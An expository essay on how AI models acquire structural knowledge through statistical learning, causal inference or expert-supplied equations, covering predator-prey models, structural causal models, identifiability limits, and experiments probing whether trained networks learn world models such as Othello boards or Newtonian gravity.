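# Statistical learning, causal learning and expert knowledge as sources of structure in AI models

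## What is structural knowledge, and what has it to do with safety?

An AI model of a system, such as a car in traffic, a patient or a power grid, is a program that turns measurements of the system into a prediction, a classification or a decision. Structural knowledge is knowledge of which parts of the system influence which others, and in what form. It differs from data recorded in one setting. A hospital can hold a million blood-pressure readings without anybody knowing what raised or lowered them. A pharmacologist who has never seen those readings can still know that a drug lowers blood pressure.

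Such knowledge can reach a model through statistical learning, causal learning or experts, according to *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025). Statistical learning means fitting a model to predict some variables from others, on the assumption that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Causal learning means inferring from data which variables cause which, in order to predict the effect of changing one of them. Expert knowledge is whatever people who know the domain can state about it, as equations, causal arrows, orderings, limits or named concepts. Ullrich and his co-authors are engineers in control theory, robotics and automated driving. Their field has well-tried ways of proving things about a machine from its equations, but a neural network does not come with such equations.

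### Predators and prey, described three ways

A small ecological system shows what is at stake. The mathematician Vito Volterra wrote down equations for two populations of fish, one of which eats the other. Alfred Lotka reached the same equations with chemical reactions in mind, as *Data science and the art of modelling* (2020) recounts. In the notation of Ullrich and colleagues they read:

dX₁/dt = X₁(ε₁ − γ₁X₂)

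dX₂/dt = −X₂(ε₂ − γ₂X₁)

X₁ is the number of prey, X₂ the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. Prey reproduce at rate ε₁ and predators eat them at rate γ₁. Predators die at rate ε₂ and turn food into offspring at rate γ₂. The equations describe the data-generating process, which is the real eating, breeding and dying that produces the counts an ecologist collects.

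In *Causal models for dynamical systems*, Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020) simulate the equations with ε₁ = 0.1 and the other three rates at 0.05, starting from 1 unit of prey and 1.5 of predators. The two populations cycle around a balance point at X₁ = ε₂/γ₂ and X₂ = ε₁/γ₁, or 1 unit of prey and 2 of predators. The swings never die out, and a small one takes about 89 time units. Peters and colleagues then halve the prey's reproduction rate and start the predators at 2. The balance point moves to 1 unit of each, and small swings now take about 126 time units. Halving the prey's reproduction rate therefore halves the level around which the predators swing but leaves the prey's level unchanged. Few people would guess this from the old curves, but it follows from the equations in one line of algebra.

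Halving the rate is an intervention, meaning that somebody changes part of the system from outside while the rest works as before. Here, only the first equation changes. A change in how predators hunt would alter both equations, because Peters and colleagues use a single rate for both the predators' eating and the offspring that result from it.

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) considers a blunter intervention on rabbits and wolves. Wardens hold the number of wolves at some value ξ, written do(X₂ = ξ), by shooting any surplus and releasing replacements from a reserve. The equation dX₂/dt = 0 then replaces the second equation, and the rabbits grow or shrink exponentially at rate ε₁ − γ₁ξ. With the numbers above, they die out if the wardens keep more than 2 units of wolves and multiply without limit if they keep fewer. (The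 paper gives extinction as the outcome for almost every ξ, but its equation yields extinction only above the threshold.) No real meadow can hold unlimited rabbits. The equations allow it because they leave out the grass, and structure that experts write down can be wrong through omissions like this.

The second description is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Each variable has an arrow coming into it from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, so prey and predators each have an arrow to the other and one to themselves. The intervention do(X₂ = ξ) removes the arrows into the predators and leaves the others. Someone who has only the graph can tell that fixing the wolf population will affect the rabbits, but not whether the rabbits will die out, because the graph omits every rate and the form of every equation. Two species that compete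 for the same grass, or two that help each other, would have the same four arrows.

Feedback is a further difficulty because the standard theory of causal graphs forbids cycles. One solution is to draw a separate copy of each variable for every time step, with arrows running only from earlier copies to later ones. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) describes this as common for systems that move in discrete steps. Another is to leave out time and describe the state in which the system comes to rest. Mooij and colleagues worked out when that is legitimate, and the predator-prey equations do not meet their conditions because the system never comes to rest. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) nevertheless lists predator-prey ecosystems among the cases that suit a timeless graph with cycles. That may be reasonable for ecosystems whose swings fade, or for counts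 taken at long intervals, but it is not true of these equations in general. Even for systems that do settle, Blom, Bongers and Mooij consider the usual causal models too inflexible, according to *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026).

The third description is a statistical predictor. Ullrich and colleagues suggest a long short-term memory network, a neural network with an internal memory, which an engineer would train on past counts to forecast the next ones. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about wolves to build it, which is a large advantage. But the four rates are somewhere in the network's weights, mixed with everything else, and there is no place to enter "the wardens hold the wolves at 3". Ullrich and colleagues postulate that the trained network nonetheless contains the meaning of the four rates, and structural knowledge as well. That seems too strong a claim, because an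 undisturbed predator-prey system repeats the same cycle for ever, so a network that stored one cycle would forecast perfectly while containing nothing about who eats whom. When the prey began to breed half as fast, the cycle would slow down and centre on half as many predators, and nothing in that network's training would have prepared it for the change.

### What a statistical learner takes for granted

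The stored cycle fails for a reason that lies in the theory of statistical learning itself. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set the theory out for a learner that receives m pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y, and looks for a function f with a small expected error:

R[f] = ∫ c(y, f(x)) dp(x, y)

Here c is the loss for a wrong answer and p is the distribution from which the pairs come. Since p is unknown, the learner cannot compute R and instead minimises the average loss on the m training pairs. Theorems guarantee that this average is close to R if the set of candidate functions is not too rich for the amount of data. If the set can fit any labels at all, as lookup tables from names to telephone numbers can, the theorems give no useful guarantee.

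These theorems require the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair comes from the same p and no pair depends on the others. The guarantee covers new cases only if they also come from p. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. When there is such a shift, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write, "all bets are off". Their example is a vision system that recognises cows well but may fail on a cow standing on a beach, because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in the training pictures.

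### Structural causal models

A structural causal model keeps more than a graph and less than a full set of differential equations. For each variable Xᵢ it has an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its parents in the graph), fᵢ is a fixed function, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything outside the model. The usual version adds two assumptions: the graph has no cycles, and the noise terms are independent of one another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) spells out the price of dropping them. If two variables share a cause that nobody measured, their noise terms can become dependent. If there is feedback, one can no longer compute the variables in order from causes to effects, and one needs extra conditions to make sure that the equations have a solution and only one.

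The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so the two sides cannot change places. Replacing the line for Xᵢ with Xᵢ := x models the intervention do(Xᵢ = x). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a two-line example in which observing a variable and setting it lead to different predictions. The model is X := U and Y := 3X + V, where the noise terms U and V are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If somebody sets X to 1, Y will lie around 3. If somebody sets Y to 5, X will still lie around 0. But if somebody only observes that Y is 5, the best guess for X is 1.5, because a high Y is a sign of a high X.

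We can also use the functions to answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Suppose that X was 2 and Y was 6.5. Then V must have been 0.5, so if X had been 1 in that case, Y would have been 3.5.

This matters because different structures can look the same in data alone. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with made-up measurements of two genes whose activity has the same strong positive correlation with a trait of the organism. Gene A directly causes the trait. Gene B has no effect on it, but a third factor drives both gene B and the trait. If a biologist knocks out gene A, setting its activity to zero, the trait is lowered because A appears in the trait's assignment, whereas knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged. Both genes are equally useful for predicting the trait in untouched organisms,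 but the difference between them is crucial when looking for a drug target.

A causal graphical model specifies less than a structural causal model. It has the graph and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes, but no functions or noise terms. It can be used to predict the effect of an intervention but not to answer counterfactual questions, which require inferring the noise in a single case. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare the four kinds of model side by side; the question marks are in the original.

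| Can the model ... | Mechanistic (e.g. differential equations) | Structural causal | Causal graphical | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict new cases when the data are i.i.d.? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| predict after a shift or an intervention? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| answer counterfactual questions? | yes | yes | no | no |
| give physical insight? | yes | ? | ? | no |
| be learned from data? | ? | ? | ? | yes |

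As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state, the yeses in the mechanistic column hold only if the equations are right. The example of the unlimited rabbits shows what happens when they are wrong. Statistical models are widely used despite their three noes because they have the only plain yes in the last row.

### A corollary that is really a postulate

Ullrich and colleagues connect the differential equations to the causal models with what they call the Common Structural Knowledge Corollary. Take a data-generating process D that a differential equation describes, and write Σ(D) for the structural knowledge in that equation. Let M be a causal model of the same variables, possibly a learned one, and G its graph. Then, they claim,

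G(M) ≡ Σ(M) ⊆ Σ(D)

In words, the graph holds part of the structure in the equation and nothing that the equation lacks.

The name "corollary" is misleading, because there is no theorem for it to follow from. The paper introduces the claim with "We postulate", gives no proof, and does not formally define Σ. It illustrates the claim with two examples, the predator-prey system and a machine that wears out. Slight wear changes the numbers in the machine's equations a little, but the equations and the graph stay valid. Once a part deforms, both are wrong and somebody has to revise them.

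The postulate holds almost by construction for a graph read off correct equations, because Peters and colleagues and Mooij and colleagues define the graph that way. It can easily fail for a graph that an algorithm has learned from data. A single false arrow adds something to the graph that is not in the equation, and false arrows are a real possibility when several graphs fit the same observations. The postulate is best read as describing what a causal learner delivers when it succeeds.

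### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Knowing the direction of even one causal arrow is useful when data shift. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the altitudes and average temperatures of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes differ between the two countries, but the physics by which altitude affects temperature is the same. A rule learned in one country for predicting temperature from altitude should therefore work in the other, while a rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not.

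*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a general argument. Suppose the input X causes the output Y. Then P(Y|X), the probability of each output given the input, is the mechanism itself, and there is no reason why it should change just because the mix of inputs P(X) has changed. A change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) the same is called covariate shift. It is the mildest kind of shift, but it can still cause errors, because a learner with limited data tends to pick a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common but can be badly wrong where they were rare.

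Many tasks run the other way, from effect to cause. When a machine reads handwritten digits, the writer's intention to write a 7 is the cause and the image is the effect, so the machine predicts the cause. The stable part is now P(X|Y), the way in which intentions turn into images, and what the machine needs depends on how common each digit is:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X)

If a certain scrawl appears in 10 per cent of sevens and 2 per cent of ones, and the two digits are equally common, the scrawl has an 83 per cent chance of being a seven. If ones outnumber sevens nine to one, that chance falls to 36 per cent, so the best guess changes from seven to one even though people write the digits the same way. Ullrich and colleagues call this target shift. An engineer who knows the direction of the arrow and the new frequencies can correct for it with the formula above.

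Both arguments depend on the mechanism being independent of its inputs. This is plausible for altitude and temperature, but less plausible where people are part of the mechanism. Ullrich and colleagues give the prediction of other road users as a case with no purely physical mechanism to rely on. Neither argument helps once the mechanism itself has changed, as it did when the prey began to breed more slowly.

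### Why this is a safety matter

Machines in the physical world often face such changes. Ullrich and colleagues mention noisy signals, production tolerances, recalibrated sensors and a car near the limit of its grip, where its rate of turning depends on the controls differently than in normal driving. A model trained on normal driving has had little data from that region, where a wrong prediction can do the most harm. An engineer, an approval authority or the driver has to judge whether to trust the model there. A high score on the old data is not enough to decide this, because it averages over conditions that no longer hold.

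With equations or a graph, that person can at least go through the assumptions one by one and ask whether each still holds under the new conditions. They might ask, for example, whether the tyres still grip as the model assumes or only the load has changed. A model that only maps inputs to outputs has no such list of assumptions to check, because any structure it has learned is hidden. Ullrich and colleagues therefore also want checks that run while the system is in use.

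## What can data alone settle about structure?

A learner with unlimited data from one undisturbed setting would have the exact joint distribution of the measured variables, meaning the probability of every combination of their values. If two structures produce the same joint distribution, no learner, whatever its size or design, can use such data to tell them apart. A feature of the structure is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

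### Two variables

Data alone cannot always settle even the direction of a single arrow. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y := 0.8X + V, where V is independent normal noise with variance 0.36. Then Y also has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with X is 0.8. In the reversed model, Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and X := 0.8Y + W, where W is independent normal noise with variance 0.36. Both models give the same means, variances and correlation, which determine the whole distribution when the variables are jointly normal.

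Under either model, observing X = 2 gives an expected Y of 1.6. But under the intervention do(X = 2), the expected Y is 1.6 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. A hidden common cause could also produce the correlation of 0.8, as it did for gene B and the trait. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen trace these three explanations to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that every statistical dependence arises in one of these ways.

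### What a third variable adds

In one respect, the problem gets easier with more variables. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if X doesn't help predict Z once Y is known. In a chain X → Y → Z, the two ends are dependent, but they are conditionally independent given the middle. The same holds for the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z, so all three graphs have the same pattern of dependence and conditional independence.

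A collider, X → Y ← Z, has two causes of one effect, and its pattern is the opposite. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and across all cars the two may have nothing to do with each other. Among cars that won't start, they are dependent: if the tank turns out to be full, the battery is probably flat. (A garage that only sees cars that won't start would therefore find a correlation between two causally unrelated faults. Reichenbach's three explanations leave out this kind of selection bias.)

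Graphs that imply the same conditional independences belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Two graphs are in the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count 25 graphs without cycles on three variables. Under this rule, they fall into 11 classes. Only the graph without arrows and the three graphs in which two unlinked variables both cause the third have a class to themselves. For the other 21 graphs, the independences do not determine the direction of every arrow.

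### Effects that cancel

Two assumptions connect the causal graph to independences in the data. The causal Markov condition is that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of all others except its direct and indirect effects. Any structural causal model without cycles and with independent noise terms satisfies this condition. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies. It can fail even in such models.

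The classic case comes from Germund Hesslow, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells it. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly. They also prevent pregnancies, and pregnancy is itself a cause of thrombosis. Treat all three as continuous quantities for simplicity, and write X₁ for the pill, X₂ for pregnancy and X₃ for thrombosis. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, the model is

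X₁ := U₁

X₂ := αX₁ + U₂

X₃ := βX₁ + γX₂ + U₃

with independent standard normal noise. Substituting the second line into the third gives

X₃ = (β + αγ)X₁ + γU₂ + U₃

If α is −0.5, γ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the bracket is zero. The pill and thrombosis are then independent even though an arrow connects them. They become dependent given pregnancy, which is the pattern of a collider. An analyst who assumes faithfulness would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy, and could not detect the mistake from any amount of observational data on these three variables. Some cancellations along longer paths are detectable, because no graph fits the resulting pattern faithfully.

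The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If α, β and γ were drawn from continuous ranges, the probability that β = −αγ would be zero. This argument is reasonable where nobody tuned the coefficients, but engineers tune some systems to produce this kind of cancellation. A good thermostat increases the heating on cold days by just enough to keep a room at 20 degrees, so the room's temperature hardly varies with the weather even though the weather constantly affects it. Faithfulness is therefore a risky assumption for any system that contains a regulator.

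Near-cancellation is a more common problem. If β were 0.28 instead of 0.3, the correlation between the pill and thrombosis would be about −0.017, and it would take about 27,000 observations to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculate how often this happens. They draw the coefficients of linear models uniformly between −1 and 1 and check whether every correlation that the graph does not force to zero, including correlations with other variables held fixed, exceeds a threshold λ. Even for sparse graphs with 10 variables, 2 neighbours per variable on average and a λ of only 0.01, the share of models that fail this test can be "surprisingly large". Real coefficients need not be uniform, so this share is not an estimate of how often analysts go wrong.

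Uhler and colleagues also point out that a little outside knowledge would remove the difficulty. If one knew that the three variables came in the order X₁, X₂, X₃, one would only have to test whether each of the three possible arrows has a coefficient of zero, and it would no longer matter whether the paths cancel.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that the examples so far are typical. The hierarchy was proposed by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Its three layers are seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). According to their causal hierarchy theorem, the answers to all the questions at one layer almost never determine the answers to all the questions at a higher layer.

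In one of their examples, half of the patients receive a treatment and half recover from a disease, with no correlation between the two. Each patient has two hidden traits, each set by a fair coin. In one world, the first coin decides who gets the treatment and the second decides who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another world, doctors treat exactly those patients whose two coins agree. Patients whose first coin is heads recover whether or not they are treated. Those with tails and then heads would recover only if treated, but they never are. Those with two tails are treated and do not recover. Both worlds produce the same records, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treatment and outcome. Yet treating everybody would leave recovery at 50 per cent in the first world and raise it to 75 per cent in the second.

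A randomised trial would distinguish these worlds, but it would still leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose half of the patients in each group recover and the rest die. The treatment might have no effect on anyone, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second.

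"Almost never" means here that a structural causal model drawn at random, from any smooth probability distribution over such models, has probability 0 of having a collapse. Collapses do exist. For example, if a coin toss sets X and Y is always an exact copy of X, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual. Such exceptions occur only in the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Observations alone never settle all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves the same claim.

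This theorem doesn't rule out answering some causal questions from observational data. A collapse would require the data to answer all causal questions, and the proof allows the rival models any hidden common causes they need. Once an analyst rules out some of those models by assumption, the data may well settle the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result.

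### What finite data do to the tests

Real data are finite, so an analyst has to test for independence and will sometimes get the wrong answer. A test has a level of 5 per cent if it rejects independence in at most 5 per cent of samples when the variables are independent. Its power is the probability that it rejects independence when they are dependent. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, study tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They prove that if such a test has a level of 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, its power is at most 5 per cent against every dependent one. The test is therefore no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5 per cent of the time.

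Conditional independence can depend on digits of Z that nobody measures. Suppose that X and Y are dependent given Z, and that we change the digits of Z from the tenth decimal place onwards to encode the value of X. Anyone with the exact Z now knows X, so Y provides no further information about X, and the two are conditionally independent given Z. Someone who measures Z to nine places would see no difference.

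This problem does not arise when testing whether X and Y are independent without a third variable. One can shuffle the values of Y many times and check whether the real pairing looks unusual among the shuffled ones. If Z takes only a few values, such as male and female, one can test within each group separately. For continuous Z, Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a suitable test takes some knowledge of the domain. They propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z by regression, then testing whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test's guarantee then depends on how well the regressions work, which statisticians at least have experience in judging.

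Many common tests offer a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require. For each independent distribution, the rate of false alarms eventually falls to 5 per cent, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. For years it was not known whether a test with this weaker guarantee could eventually detect every dependence. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that none can. For any such test, there are dependent distributions against which its power stays as close to 5 per cent as one likes, however much data one collects. Sutherland also constructs a test whose power eventually exceeds 5 per cent against every dependence and approaches 100 per cent against all that are strong enough on a chosen scale. An analyst who knows how X depends on Z, or who can assume that the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with Z, can obtain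 stronger guarantees.

Information hidden in the tenth decimal place is not the usual problem in a hospital's data. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, doubt that it explains the frequent failures of popular tests. They studied a widely used family of tests and found that errors in estimating how X and Y depend on Z play a key role in false alarms. Better regression can reduce these more ordinary errors, but until then a false alarm can add a false link to the graph, and a missed dependence can remove a real one.

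The number of possible graphs also grows rapidly with the number of variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report 29,281 graphs without cycles for five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer checking a billion graphs per second would take over 130 years to get through all the ten-variable graphs, so algorithms that learn graphs have to search selectively.

### What experiments add

Randomising a variable means intervening to set its value at random. In the two-variable example, an experimenter would randomise X. If Y then changes with X, X causes Y. If it doesn't, the original correlation must come from Y causing X or from a hidden common cause.

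Eberhardt and colleagues work out how many experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph on N variables. Randomising one variable in a pair shows whether it acts on the other, but a negative result could mean either that the arrow runs the other way or that there is no arrow. Leaving both unrandomised shows whether they are linked. Randomising both reveals nothing about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them. Each pair therefore needs two informative tests.

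If experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal structure of N variables when N is greater than two, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If they can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough, and no smaller number is enough in the worst case. Experimenters randomise half of the variables, then half of each half, and so on, until every pair has been in at least one experiment where one variable was randomised and the other was not. When N is a power of 2, the total includes one round of passive observation. For 64 variables, this method takes 7 rounds instead of 63. If each experiment can randomise at most 8 of the 64 variables, the corresponding formula gives 19.

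These numbers are encouraging, but they rest on generous assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues exclude hidden common causes, feedback and selection bias, assume faithfulness, and suppose that each experiment reveals the independences exactly, as if it had unlimited data. They count experiments, each of which may need thousands of subjects. Some variables, such as a patient's age, cannot be randomised at all. Experiments also don't always correct the errors that arise when faithfulness fails. In Hesslow's example, a trial that randomised only the pill would correctly find no overall effect on thrombosis, but the false collider would still fit the results. Finding the error would require an intervention on pregnancy or thrombosis.

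### Must the missing knowledge come from people?

Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, argues that much of a model's structure must come from outside the data. He rejects the idea that all knowledge comes from observed data and that machines should therefore learn everything from data too. He wants learning to draw on "man-made models of how data are generated" as well. His first reason is speed. Evolution may have produced human intelligence from raw experience, but it took far too long to be a useful method. When Covid-19 broke out, the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act quickly using earlier models of how epidemics spread. Pearl adds that a machine must store its knowledge in a form that lets it answer questions about interventions, and that its users think in terms of cause and effect and need answers in those terms.

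These reasons are practical, and someone with enough time and data might dismiss the first. The causal hierarchy theorem gives a logical reason, which Bareinboim and colleagues sum up with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage "no causes in, no causes out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise hold that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Evolution is consistent with this, because animals act on their surroundings, so their experience includes interventions as well as observations.

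But the assumptions need not be specific to the domain. Faithfulness is an assumption about causal systems in general, and it is often enough to recover part of a graph. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe another general assumption that can even determine the direction of a single arrow. Suppose the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise, Y := f(X) + V. In most cases, no model of the same form then fits in the reverse direction. For example, let X and V both be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y := X + V. The spread of Y is the same at every value of X. In the reverse direction, Y = 0 is compatible with any X from −1 to 1 while Y = 2 is compatible only with X = 1, so the noise would depend on Y. The argument does not apply to the opening example because linear functions with normal noise are the notable exception.

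Data from varied environments can help even there. Suppose that in a second hospital the variance of X is 4 instead of 1, while the mechanism Y := 0.8X + V stays the same. If X causes Y, only the variance of X has changed. If Y causes X instead, the variance of Y must have risen from 1 to 2.92, the coefficient of Y in the equation for X from 0.8 to about 1.10, and the noise variance in that equation from 0.36 to about 0.49, all at once. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms, which would make X the likely cause.

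I find this reply to Pearl largely convincing as far as it goes.

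## What structure do statistical learners pick up without being told?

Training adjusts a statistical learner's parameters only to reduce prediction errors, so any structural knowledge the learner acquires is a by-product. An analyst, by contrast, can compare several environments to find out which way a causal arrow points.

There are two reasons to expect a statistical learner to pick up the mechanism behind its data, and the first is compression. Given four rates and two starting populations, the predator-prey equations generate every count an ecologist could make in an undisturbed pond. If the training data come from a thousand ponds with different rates, storing each pond's cycle separately takes a lot of memory, but the equations have the same form for every pond. A network too small to memorise its data has to rely on such regularities, and the mechanism is often the most compact one.

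The second reason is that varied training data contain unlabelled interventions. Suppose X causes Y, each takes ten values, and hospitals differ only in how common each value of X is. A model made of P(X) and P(Y|X) has 9 + 90 free probabilities, and only the first 9 change from one hospital to the next. A model made of P(Y) and P(X|Y) also has 99, but in general all of them change. A meta-learner, which practises on many hospitals in order to adapt quickly to the next one, therefore benefits from splitting its model into P(X) and P(Y|X), the causal direction. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed treating the model that adapts fastest as the causal one. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the causal model adapts many times faster after a change to the cause. If the mechanism P(Y|X) changes instead, the causal model has 90 numbers to relearn and, by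 this count, loses most of its advantage.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but is not part of the mechanism of interest. If grass in the background predicts cows as well as the animal's shape does, the network will tend to use whichever is easier to fit. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that compress what they observe into an internal state and predict how each action will change it. These networks predict well, but their internal states often correspond poorly to the causal factors.

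A shortcut can make accurate predictions. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts planetary positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation implies those ellipses and also explains much that Kepler's rule does not cover, such as the force on a planet. The ellipse is good enough for predicting where Mars will be next month, but it becomes a shortcut when the model is supposed to answer questions about forces.

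### Looking inside: Othello

Researchers often study this question with the board game Othello, because they know the true state of the board after every move. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. The network learned to represent the board internally, as Richens and Everitt (2024) recount in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

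The first evidence came from probes, which are small models trained to predict a known fact, such as the colour of the tile on a certain square, from a network's activations (the numbers its units compute). If a simple probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form. The researchers also altered the activations to encode a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. This is stronger evidence because it shows that the network's output depends on the encoded board.

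Causal abstraction extends the second method to whole computations. A researcher writes a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a set of activations. In this model, the moves played determine the board, and the board determines the legal next moves. The researcher then runs the network on two games, copies the activations for one square from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the small model implies. If it does across many swaps, the small model is a good summary of what the network computes.

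Researchers have raised several objections to these methods. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that many different descriptions of the state may be predictable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses. The results also depend on how the state is encoded. Probes on the Othello network gave different results when the pieces were labelled "black or white" than when they were labelled "mine or the opponent's", although anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that with a trained probe, it is unclear whether the structure is in the network, the probe or the two together. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from a record of the moves alone. Causal abstraction has the same weakness if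 the researcher allows the matching between activations and variables to be arbitrarily complicated.

Richens and his co-authors also argue that altering activations risks circularity, because expecting a network to respond sensibly to a changed internal board almost assumes that it already has a causal model. This objection seems too strong for the Othello result, since the experimenters observed the sensible response and could have observed a different one. The objection does apply to anyone who assumes the response in cases that nobody has tested.

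### The inductive bias probe

Researchers can also study a model's behaviour instead of its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. Nearly all the turns the networks proposed were legal, but their routes implied a map with streets that do not exist, and the networks often failed when they had to take detours.

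That study examined a fixed network on a single task. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues developed a test of how a network learns new tasks. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to favour when extrapolating. If a network has absorbed the structure of a system, it should favour functions that depend only on the system's state. The researchers therefore created many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tuned the network on each (continued its training briefly), and compared its answers on inputs it had not seen.

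When the number of states is finite, two scores are computed. The first is high if inputs with the same state get the same answer, and the second is high if inputs with different states get different answers across the made-up tasks. Both are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect first score but a very low second score.

Their main experiment repeats the step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

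They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true force vectors as examples, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. The true law is

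F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. As a check, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar examples. The same search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

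The positions reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass, because the simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another and each planet is far lighter than its sun. A heavy planet and a light one therefore follow practically the same path, and no learner could recover the mass from such data. The tests largely allow for this, but the network still failed both. In our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every system on which they evaluated the network, so that only the distance varied within a system.

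The network did not extrapolate by Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but this goes further than the evidence. All five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The search may have returned five unrelated formulas because no short formula fits the network's predictions, in which case each formula would just be a different bad fit.

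*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. The follow-up paper finds that general assumptions such as smoothness in space and locality in time, which contain little about gravity, are enough to fix this. It also finds that the network learns a Keplerian model, based on the geometry of the orbit, from a long history of positions and a Newtonian model, based on forces, from a short one. This makes sense because a long record is enough to fit an ellipse, whereas two or three recent positions give little more than the current velocity and how it is changing.

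Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force on it at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, even though the models' training text covers Newton's law. This is weak evidence about current models, because all three are now more than a year old, the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

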